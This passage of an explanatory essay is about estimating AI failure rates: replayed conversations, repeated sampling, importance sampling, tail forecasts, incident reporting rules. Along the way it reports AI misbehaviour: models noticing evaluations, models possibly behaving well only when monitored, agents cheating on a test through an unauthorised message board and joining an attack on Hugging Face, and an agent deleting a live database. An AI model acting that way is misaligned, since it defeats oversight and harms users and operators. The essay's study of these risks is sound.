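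Replayed conversations also look less like tests. Some models recognise when they are being evaluated, which may change how they behave. A model asked to spot tests flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at close to the same rate as real ones.

The forecasts and the later checks use the same graders, so a close match shows that OpenAI can predict how often its graders will flag something. Estimating the true failure rate still requires the usual correction for the graders' errors.

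The other limit is that a simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. The expected number of cases grows only in proportion to the number of conversations, so OpenAI would have to replay 100 million to expect ten cases of a failure this rare.

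### Running the same request many times

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that succeeds once may fail on the fortieth try. Engineers who test electronics expose hidden faults by running parts hot or at high voltage. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models.

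Broadwater took 90 prompts from a benchmark of risky requests, five from each of 18 categories such as fraud and privacy. Four models answered each prompt up to 100 times. Some runs used a higher temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Another model judged every answer. Anything other than a safe, coherent response counted as a failure, including a vague answer without a clear refusal.

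In a conventional test with three runs per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs per prompt miss failures.

Repetition probably isn't the main reason for this gap, because the average failure rate over the same 90 prompts should be about the same whether each prompt runs three times or a hundred. The two tests may have graded answers differently, since applying the short test's scoring to the longer test's results gives Gemma about 0.88 rather than 0.978. Repetition does improve the estimate for each prompt. After three runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on that prompt's failure rate is 63%, and after 100 it falls to 3%.

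Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.8 to make failures more common didn't work well either. The failure rates of three models barely changed, and GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Even if failures had become more common, nobody has a tested formula for converting a model's failure rate at high temperature into its rate at normal settings. Engineers have such formulas for many electronic parts.

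Broadwater then estimates the number of failures in service by multiplying the failure probability $p$ by the number of requests $Q$:

$$\text{expected failures} = Q \times p$$

For Gemma, this gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests, but only if every request resembles those 90 prompts and the 18 risk categories are equally common. If one real request in 1,000 resembles them, 100,000 requests will include about 100 risky ones, and Gemma will fail on about 20 of those. The test provides no information about the other 99,900. Broadwater says that the estimates depend on the kind of use tested. This dependence matters far more than the precision gained by running each prompt 100 times.

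The result also depends on the definition of failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma's failure rate falls to 5.4% and GPT-OSS's to 1.3%, so Gemma fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS rather than two and a half times.

The retailer could use the method properly by collecting 90 wordings that fraudsters have tried and running each one 100 times. If the agent pays on 2% of runs, the retailer should multiply 2% by the number of fraud attempts, not by all 100,000 daily requests. It would have to estimate that number from random audits and assume that next month's fraudsters will use similar wordings.

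Some failures appear only after thousands of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Testing all five models this way took more than 15 million answers. To save effort, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the first few results to choose which prompts to run again. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the failure rate among the chosen prompts would overstate the rate for the whole set.

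### Choosing scenarios and weighting them

Developers of driverless cars recreate dangerous situations in a simulator or on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. This is called scenario-based testing. A scenario might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, with many versions for different speeds, distances and weather.

Testers choose difficult situations on purpose, so a raw count of failures in such tests doesn't give the failure rate in real driving. Testers can calculate that rate if they know how often each scenario occurs on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, multiply each scenario's failure rate by its share of real driving and add the results, as the retailer did with its types of request. Here is an invented example with three scenarios.

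| Scenario | Share of real situations | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Turning across traffic | 9.9% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 3,000 | 106 | | 0.15% |

The car failed 3.5% of its tests, but its estimated failure rate in real driving is 0.15%. More than half of that estimate comes from following other cars. The car failed only one of 1,000 tests in that scenario, so its true failure rate there could plausibly be as high as 0.56%, which would make the overall rate nearly four times the estimate. Testing the pedestrian scenario another 10,000 times wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

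Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing, as companies practise it, lacks this kind of calculation. Without it, developers have no principled rule for when to stop testing. They often aim for coverage, which means testing some proportion of the possible combinations of conditions such as speed, distance and weather. But the number of combinations depends on arbitrary choices. Dividing speeds into steps of one mile per hour instead of five makes five times as many combinations to cover.

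A developer can also test every combination on the list without learning how often the car will crash. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer, either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing hundreds of those may help less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

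In their own model, scenario testing can be better or worse than random driving at finding a fault. Say a fault makes a car fail in 1% of left turns, and the developer can run 1,000 tests. Scenario testing divides them equally among ten scenarios, so left turns get 100 tests and the fault has a 63% chance of being found. Testing in 1,000 random situations has a 1% chance of finding it if left turns make up 0.1% of real situations, and a 99% chance if they make up half. Finding the fault matters much more when left turns are that common.

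Most scenario tests run in simulators, so the simulator also has to be realistic. In an example with made-up numbers, Zhao and colleagues first compare near misses in 500 situations on the road with near misses in a simulator. After improving the simulator, they are 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. They then run 50,000 simulated situations and find a near-miss rate of 2.8%. The larger sample reduces the random error to about 0.15 points, but they have to add the possible 2-point difference between simulator and road, so the real rate could be from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road tests alone had 17 near misses, which gives a range of 1.8% to 5.0%. The 50,000 simulated tests do not narrow this range, because the simulator's possible error is larger than the random error in the road tests.

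### Making failures more common on purpose

Importance sampling applies the same kind of weighting to individual tests. The tester makes dangerous cases more common than they are in real use, then weights each result by the case's probability in real use divided by its probability in testing.

Suppose that in the pedestrian scenario, only 1% of pedestrians who step out do so within ten metres of the car. If the tester makes these close cases half of the tests, each one gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the car fails 100 of the 500 close tests and none of the 500 others, its estimated failure rate in this scenario is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10%. The tester would have needed about 50,000 tests to see 100 failures without importance sampling.

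Angell and colleagues do this with a language model's answers. They first create an unsafe version of the model. To do so, they record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference and add it back while the model is writing. The unsafe version gives harmful answers much more often, and each one receives a weight:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

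Here $k$ is the number of answers, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the real model gives answer $x_i$, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the unsafe version does. $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000.

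In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked their estimates against ordinary sampling with 10,000 answers per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much smaller than 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has shown that these are accurate.

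The method requires an unsafe version that can give every harmful answer the real model can. Angell and colleagues meet this condition formally by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour, but a possible answer may still never appear among 1,000 samples. Suppose the unsafe version usually fails by agreeing to a fraudulent refund, while the real agent more often fails by misreading the date on a receipt. The sample would then contain few or no misread dates, so the estimate would probably be too low, and the retailer could not tell this from the results.

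An estimate for one request is also a poor predictor for similar requests. The researchers had another model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request that weren't meant to trick anyone. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. The retailer would therefore need estimates for many wordings, weighted by how often customers use them. It would also need access to the model's internal workings, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide.

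### Near misses and the worst cases

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so developers can count them sooner. If the share of near misses that become crashes is known, the calculation is simple:

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \text{share of near misses that become crashes}$$

With 17 near misses in 500 situations, and one crash for every 1,000 near misses, a car would crash about once in 29,000 situations. The ratio of crashes to near misses is hard to establish. A developer could take it from human drivers or an older version of the software, but the new version may fail differently. A car that brakes late but reliably has many near misses and few crashes, while one that occasionally doesn't detect a pedestrian at all may hit somebody without a near miss beforehand. For the refund agent, a near miss might be a wrong payment that the fraud filter blocked, but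 counting these is little help in estimating how often the agent will pay out on frauds that the filter can't recognise.

Subset simulation measures the missing share instead of assuming it. The tester runs many simulations, keeps the 10% that came closest to failing, and starts new runs from near those. Each repetition reaches outcomes about one-tenth as likely as the last, so reaching a failure with a probability of 1 in a million takes six steps. At 1,000 runs per step, that would be about 6,000 runs. According to *SCARCE* (2026), ordinary sampling needs about 100 divided by the failure probability, which here is 100 million runs.

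This requires a score for how close a run came to failure. For a car, the score might be its smallest distance from another vehicle. A language model's answer has no obvious equivalent, so *SCARCE* learns a score from the model's internal activity. If the score doesn't lead toward the real failures, the chain of steps may end without finding any. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to compare such methods that still works when some of them estimate a probability of zero. The paper covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

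Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a test. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model behaves badly, even if it never actually did so in the test. They then ask how high the worst probability will be when the model receives many more requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They found that it approximately follows

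$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of test requests cause a failure with a probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and the worst 0.1% with a probability of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then cause a failure about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 tries for the worst in a test of 1,000.

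The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests, which makes the simpler method worse for safety.

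Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation, but a model can give dangerous instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The main assumption is that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 in their experiments, while a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many requests as a test. Angell and colleagues used a similar approach to predict the worst case among unseen requests, and their forecast was accurate. But they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests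 between the measured and unseen groups, so almost every "unseen" request was a new version of one they had already measured.

### What a clean test says about an unseen failure

A failure that has never happened may be one the retailer already fears, such as showing one customer another customer's address, or one that nobody has thought of. The methods differ in what they can estimate about each kind.

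| Method | A known kind of failure that didn't appear | A kind nobody has thought of |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | An upper limit on its rate, if future use is similar and the grader would notice it | An open-ended audit may find it if it is common enough |
| Repeated testing | An upper limit for the prompts tested | Only if those prompts cause it and someone reads the answers |
| Scenario tests | An upper limit for each scenario, which needs weighting | Only if it happens in a scenario on the list |
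| Importance sampling | A positive estimate, if the unsafe version produces the failure | Nothing, because the grader needs a definition |
| Near misses | An estimate, if the share that become failures is known | Little, because testers need to know what counts as close |
| Forecasts from the worst cases | An estimate for more requests of the same kind | Nothing, because the probabilities refer to a defined behaviour |

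If the retailer replayed a month's 3 million requests and no address leaked, it could put the leak rate below 1 in a million, which could still mean a leak about every ten days. Importance sampling or a forecast from the worst cases could produce a lower estimate, but the retailer would have to trust the method's assumptions because it couldn't check a rate that low before release.

Only deployment simulation has a reasonable chance of finding a new kind of failure, since it uses whatever real users happened to ask. The evidence is one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found afterward that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They call this encouraging but limited, because the behaviour was fairly common. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit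 detects anything that happens at least ten times, this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, something slightly rarer could happen more than 70,000 times a day.

New abilities are even harder to test in advance. If the retailer lets its agent change delivery addresses for the first time, no old conversations will show how customers use that ability or how thieves abuse it. The retailer could write scenarios and run them thousands of times, but it would have to guess how often each one occurs until customers started using the new ability.

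## Why most AI applications are far from this kind of evidence

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each of them had one conversation a week, they would pass 275 million conversations in under two days. RAND's formula requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's cars took years to drive almost that far. But a chatbot's developer will probably never hear what came of its bad advice, whereas when a Waymo injures someone badly, the company, the police and usually a hospital find out.

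The evidence for a reliability claim comes only from uses whose outcomes someone has checked, however many other uses there are. Suppose OpenAI had people check 10,000 random conversations a week for one kind of dangerous advice, and they found none. By the rule of three, they could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000, which could still mean 360,000 conversations a week. A service with a thousandth of the users could make the same claim about its own rate if it also checked 10,000 random conversations and found none.

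### Six applications compared

Developers of driverless cars have good evidence partly because driving makes it easy to collect. The table compares driving with five other applications.

| Application | Are failures visible? | Does anyone count use? | Do the conditions have limits? | Is there a human comparison rate? | Does the law require reports? | Are failures tolerable while developers learn? |
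|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Serious crashes, nearly always | Yes, in miles, though few operators publish them | Yes, by city, road and weather | Yes, from police and insurance records | Yes, for crashes in the US | Minor crashes, on a small scale |
| Customer service | Wrongful refusals sometimes, wrong payments rarely | Yes, in the company's logs | Mostly, by policy and permissions | Only if the company has audited its staff | Generally no | Usually, if the sums are small |
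| Coding agents | Often, but not security holes | Yes, in sessions or tool calls | Partly, by project and permissions | Rarely | Only for extreme cases | Yes with backups, no on a live database |
| Medical advice | Rarely, because the outcome comes later and elsewhere | Yes in a dedicated product, only roughly in general chat | In a dedicated product | Partly, from studies of doctors' errors | Yes, if the product is a medical device | Only if a clinician checks the advice |
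| Open-ended chat | Often not | Yes, in messages | No | No | Only for extreme cases | Yes for trivia, no for a suicidal user |
| Catastrophic misuse | Perhaps only after the disaster | No, because attackers hide their attempts | No | No | Partly | No |

In customer service, a failure often stays hidden until the customer acts on it. Air Canada's customer learned that the chatbot had misinformed him only when the airline refused him the discount. A traveller who received the same wrong answer and never applied for the discount wouldn't have noticed the error.

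Coding agents' failures are easier to notice, as Potts and Sudhof's results suggest, because a program that won't run is hard to overlook. A security hole is easier to miss because the program works normally until someone exploits the hole. Developers can usually undo a bad edit to code, but Replit's agent deleted a live database. Whether failures are tolerable therefore depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

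Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he has probably pulled a muscle. He may recover, see a doctor or die, and the conversation will look the same in each case. Researchers have studied how often doctors misdiagnose patients, but those doctors could examine the patient and order tests. Many of the chatbot's users would otherwise have asked a search engine or nobody at all, so it isn't obvious which human error rate to compare the chatbot with.

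An open-ended chat assistant may write a birthday poem, explain a tax form and talk to someone who is thinking of suicide. No human job covers all of these tasks, so there is no single human error rate to compare with the assistant's. A developer can break the problem into smaller ones by sorting the chats by topic and looking for a comparison within each.

For catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill thousands, the relevant exposure is the number of serious attempts. A developer can't get this number by counting conversations about chemistry, because some people hide what they want.

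### What money and effort could fix

Some of these gaps could be closed with more work alone. If a retailer's clerks make a payment mistake on 1 request in 1,000, the retailer needs to find about 96 mistakes to measure that rate to within 20%, which takes about 96,000 audits. At two minutes each, the audits take 3,200 hours, or just over a year and a half of one person's work.

Medical advice costs more to check, but a large AI company could afford it. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in 1 medical conversation in 1,000, doctors who spend ten minutes on each transcript would need 16,000 hours to measure the rate equally well, which would cost $2.4 million at $150 an hour. But the doctors would be judging only the text. To find out whether anyone came to harm, the company would have to follow up with users who consent, and those users may differ from the ones who don't.

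A company can also limit the operating conditions, for instance by offering a medical chatbot only to adults with colds. This makes the evidence much easier to collect, but it also makes the product much less useful.

In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues gathered obstacles to monitoring from more than 200 workshop participants and 87 papers. Several of these obstacles are practical:

- Companies lack "ground truth", meaning cases whose right answer they know. After release, such answers often come late, cost too much or never arrive.
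- Without a baseline of normal performance, nobody can decide how large a change should trigger a review.
- A system that runs across many servers leaves its logs in many places.
- Users ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones respond.
- Qualified staff are scarce, and monitoring long agent tasks is expensive.

More money would help with all of these, but it would do less about incentives. Participants said that companies have little reason to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easy to find. For example, a retailer can measure its agent's response times precisely without knowing how many of the agent's payments were wrong.

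Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find difficult but didn't measure how common each difficulty is. Their literature review stopped in June 2025, before OpenAI published its failure rates from real use. Some large developers are therefore probably further along than the report suggests, though the businesses that buy their models may not be.

### Who holds the data

Even when the necessary data exists, different organisations often hold different parts of it. For a single refund, the vendor knows which version of the model answered, the retailer has the messages and the payment, and the courier has the photo that shows whether the refund was justified. The retailer can combine these records through contracts with the other two. For medical advice, the chatbot's developer has the conversation and a hospital may have the outcome, but both have good reason under privacy law not to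 share what they hold.

Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how businesses use their models unless those businesses monitor use and pass on what they learn. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may rule out sharing too. Employees also use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

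Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not see how it is used or when it fails. The developer also can't recall the model if someone discovers a serious fault. A company that runs the model for its own customers could still measure its reliability there, but nobody can measure a failure rate for all copies.

Pan and colleagues say that detailed field data often belongs to companies and that no public repository records agents' failures together with their exposure and configuration. They consider this shortage of public data a bigger obstacle for reliability researchers than the lack of statistical methods, and want companies and universities to share more data.

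Outsiders can sometimes get access after a serious incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three researchers found during a total of six days at OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. This access was unusually good, but the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The transcripts also came mainly from one week and one incident, so they can help explain why the agents misbehaved but can't show how often such agents misbehave.

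METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If companies also recorded how many runs had no incident, they could calculate a failure rate from the same logs.

### Why incident databases give no rates

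Several organisations collect public reports of AI failures. The number of failures in such a database depends on three things:

$$\text{listed incidents} = E \times F \times r$$

Here $E$ is exposure, $F$ is the failure rate and $r$ is the share of failures that reach the database. Suppose the number of incidents listed for one AI application grows from 100 to 300 in a year. If use doubled and $r$ stayed the same, the failure rate rose by 50%. But if use grew fourfold and reporters became twice as likely to write about each failure, the failure rate fell by more than 60%. These cases look the same in the database because it records only the product $E \times F \times r$.

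Publishing exposure would solve only half of this problem, because the share of failures that reach the database would still be unknown. That share varies a great deal. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage. Rao and colleagues also cite research finding that each database uses its own criteria and that "AI incident" has no clear definition. Some harms may never produce an incident, because they affect thousands of people slightly and no single person can detect them.

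Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes of failure. This is useful because one well-documented case is enough to prove that something can go wrong. A retailer could read about the Air Canada case and add misstating a policy to its own definition of failure. To allow failure rates to be estimated, Pan and colleagues want registries to publish how many copies of a system are in use, together with task-hours or tool calls.

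### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to someone's health, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The rules for many of these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment now have until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of these products. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the delay to 2027 or 2028 in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

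The duty to report probably has little practical effect before then, because it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk. The European Commission was also still preparing guidance on how to report serious incidents when it proposed the amendment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025.

The amendment also concentrates supervision. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will be the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive reports of serious incidents. Its supervision would cover ChatGPT, but not a refund agent that a retailer builds on a vendor's model. The refund agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk, and a mistaken $40 payment would not be considered a serious incident.

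In the United States, no general federal rule requires companies to report AI failures the way NHTSA's order requires them to report crashes. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The term covers events such as a model escaping its developer's control and causing an injury or death, but not ordinary failures.

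Medical devices have much older rules. In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, so the reports include some near misses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports but warns readers not to calculate failure rates from them, because many failures go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use the devices.

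The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to requiring the data needed to calculate a failure rate. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must regularly update a safety report that includes the number sold, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. AI companies could easily meet a similar requirement, because their servers already record every request.

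Whether these rules apply depends on what the manufacturer intends its product to do. A program sold to detect cancer in scans is a medical device, but a general chatbot usually isn't, even if thousands of people ask it about lumps every day.

### Opponents who adapt

Better data and stricter reporting would help with most of the problems in the table, but some would remain even if a company recorded everything. For example, some users try to make the system fail.

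Honest customers send the refund agent whatever problem they happen to have, but fraudsters send what they think will work and learn from each refusal. Suppose the agent has refused a million fraudulent requests in a row, which by the rule of three means that fewer than 3 in a million get through. Then someone finds a wording that works half the time and posts it online, and 10,000 people try it the next day. The agent makes 5,000 wrong payments, even though it hasn't changed. The million refusals were good evidence about how it handles requests like the earlier ones, but the new requests are different.

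A longer record wouldn't fix this, because the agent's performance affects which fraud attempts come next. If the agent is hard to cheat, casual fraudsters give up, while persistent ones keep looking for a weakness. By contrast, other drivers rarely study a Waymo to learn how to make it crash.

The retailer can instead hire people to attack the agent, and measure how long they take to find a trick that works and how long its engineers take to block it. If the engineers block the trick after one day, it costs the retailer 5,000 payments; at the same rate of attempts, ten days would cost 50,000. These measurements are useful, although hired attackers may be less patient than people who can keep the money.

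A model might also cooperate when it expects monitoring and pursue other goals when it expects that detection is unlikely. Rao and colleagues cite research on this possibility. If a deployed model did this, its failures would be concentrated in the work its graders don't see, so a clean monitoring record would be weak evidence about that work. Random audits could still find the failures, but only if the model couldn't predict which actions the auditors would check and the evidence didn't depend on the model's own account.

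### Many copies of one mistake

A thousand clerks have different weaknesses, but a thousand copies of one model have mostly the same ones. Suppose the failures of any two copies on the same day have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ copies supply only as much evidence about the failure rate as this number of independent agents:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Even if $\rho$ is only 0.01, 1,200 copies provide about as much evidence as 92 independent agents. A million copies provide about as much as 100, which is the limit for any number of copies. The company can get more evidence only by waiting for days with different conditions.

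A large clean record can be very misleading in extreme cases. Suppose the refund agent works perfectly except on one day in 100,000, when a fault makes it decide every request wrongly. Its long-run failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but it would have a clean year 99.6% of the time. After a clean year of 36.5 million requests, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 12 million, which is too low by a factor of more than 100.

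Agents that communicate can also spread failures to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the METR report, counts about 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from one internal model. Treating these as 700 independent failures would greatly overestimate how much can be learned from them, because the agents were helping each other. The 58% share that joined also isn't a failure rate for OpenAI's agents in general, because the 1,200 were already cheating together on a test.

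Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, much as separately written versions of the same program have. In some teams, agents also exceeded their authority more often when they passed tasks down longer chains of agents, even when they completed more of the tasks.

### Harms too grave to count

Some failures are too severe to allow even once. Suppose a society would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an AI system causes a disaster killing a million people. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, based only on its record, would take 30,000 years without such a disaster. Running more copies wouldn't shorten the test much if they share the same faults, and each copy could add to the danger during the test.

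The average harm per failure is just as hard to measure. Pan and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and say that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If one failure in a million killed 10,000 people and the others hurt nobody, the average would be one death per 100 failures. But a researcher who studied 10,000 failures would have a 99% chance of finding no deaths, and might reasonably conclude that these failures are harmless.

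A developer can instead divide the path to a disaster into steps and measure each one. To get help with a weapon, an attacker might have to get past a filter, persuade the model, avoid an account check and then recognise which of its answers are right. If 1 attacker in 100 gets past each step, and the steps are independent, 1 in 100 million gets past all four. But attackers differ in skill, so the steps are not independent. If 1 attacker in 1,000 is an expert who gets past each step half the time, at least 1 in 16,000 attackers succeeds. A developer who measured every step correctly but assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 6,000.

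Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use of AI agents to tasks where a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. This is sensible because it lets developers learn from failures they can reverse. For the gravest harms, the case for safety has to rest mainly on evidence such as tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than on counts of disasters.

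### Whether tests can replace a record of use

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test of a deep learning system, including tests of this kind, can show how the system will behave on new inputs, because nobody has a causal theory of how it works. Deep learning, the technique behind all recent language models, adjusts billions of numbers in a network to capture patterns in data.

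Car crash tests and drug trials work because theory explains why their results carry over to untested cases. American regulators crash new cars at 35 miles per hour and can infer that a car will also protect its passengers at lower speeds, because Newton's second law, $F = m \times a$, shows that a gentler stop exerts less force. For drugs, theories about how the body absorbs a substance help researchers choose trial patients who represent future ones.

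Deep learning has no such theory. During training, a model learns any pattern that improves its performance, including accidental ones. Some models that answered questions about pictures tended to say "yes" to every question containing "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed.

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes test questions, and by accident every dangerous one contains the word "help" and no safe one does. The toy could score perfectly by refusing any request that contains "help". It would then give bomb-building instructions to a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger set of questions might remove this accident but contain others that nobody has noticed.

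They reject two possible solutions. Mathematicians can prove certain properties of small networks, but even simple properties are too hard to verify in a large language model. Researchers can also compress a large model into a smaller one, but the smaller model performs worse and is still too complicated to understand.

A good reply to part of this argument is that estimating a failure rate from a random sample of real use doesn't require any theory of how the system works, just as a pollster doesn't need to know why people vote as they do. Suppose 30% of the dangerous requests that children make don't contain "help". In a random sample of 1,000 dangerous requests from real conversations, the toy would answer about 300, and the regulator would discover the fault without understanding it. Medicine also relies on this kind of evidence. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century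 without fully knowing how they work.

Stanovsky and colleagues answer a similar objection about benchmarks of real interactions, saying that developers keep changing their models until they pass and so end up fitting the benchmark's accidental features. This is a serious problem for a fixed set of questions but a much smaller one for a fresh random sample of each week's use, because developers can't adjust a model to conversations that haven't happened yet.

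But the reply works only while the conditions stay the same. A crash engineer knows from theory that new paint won't weaken a car and that a new door frame might. The retailer has no comparable theory for predicting whether a rewritten instruction will affect how its agent handles lost parcels. It therefore has to collect new evidence after changes that may have made no difference, and it may still overlook a change that did. A model used for only a few months may be retired before that evidence is complete.

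Stanovsky and colleagues' conclusion that tests can't indicate future behaviour at all is too strong. By replaying conversations, OpenAI predicted roughly the right rates for most kinds of misbehaviour, without any theory of why the model behaved as it did. But its forecast for calculator hacking was far too low, which is the sort of surprise that Stanovsky and colleagues warn about.

They propose two sets of rules. In uses where a malfunction would be too dangerous, a person would have to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the system did in tests. In less risky uses, such as games and spam filters, the product would carry a warning label like those on cigarettes. Regulators would decide which uses belong in which group.

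Driving is a difficult case for this proposal. If regulators had required a human driver in every car indefinitely, Waymo could never have collected its 271.3 million driverless miles, and nobody would know that its cars have so few serious crashes. Permanent oversight of this kind prevents people from learning when it is no longer necessary. It is easier to defend where developers couldn't safely collect such a record.

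Human oversight doesn't remove the need to measure reliability either. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that an overseer can become a "rubber stamp" who approves whatever the system suggests. If the retailer has a clerk approve each payment, it still has to find out how many wrong payments the clerk lets through.
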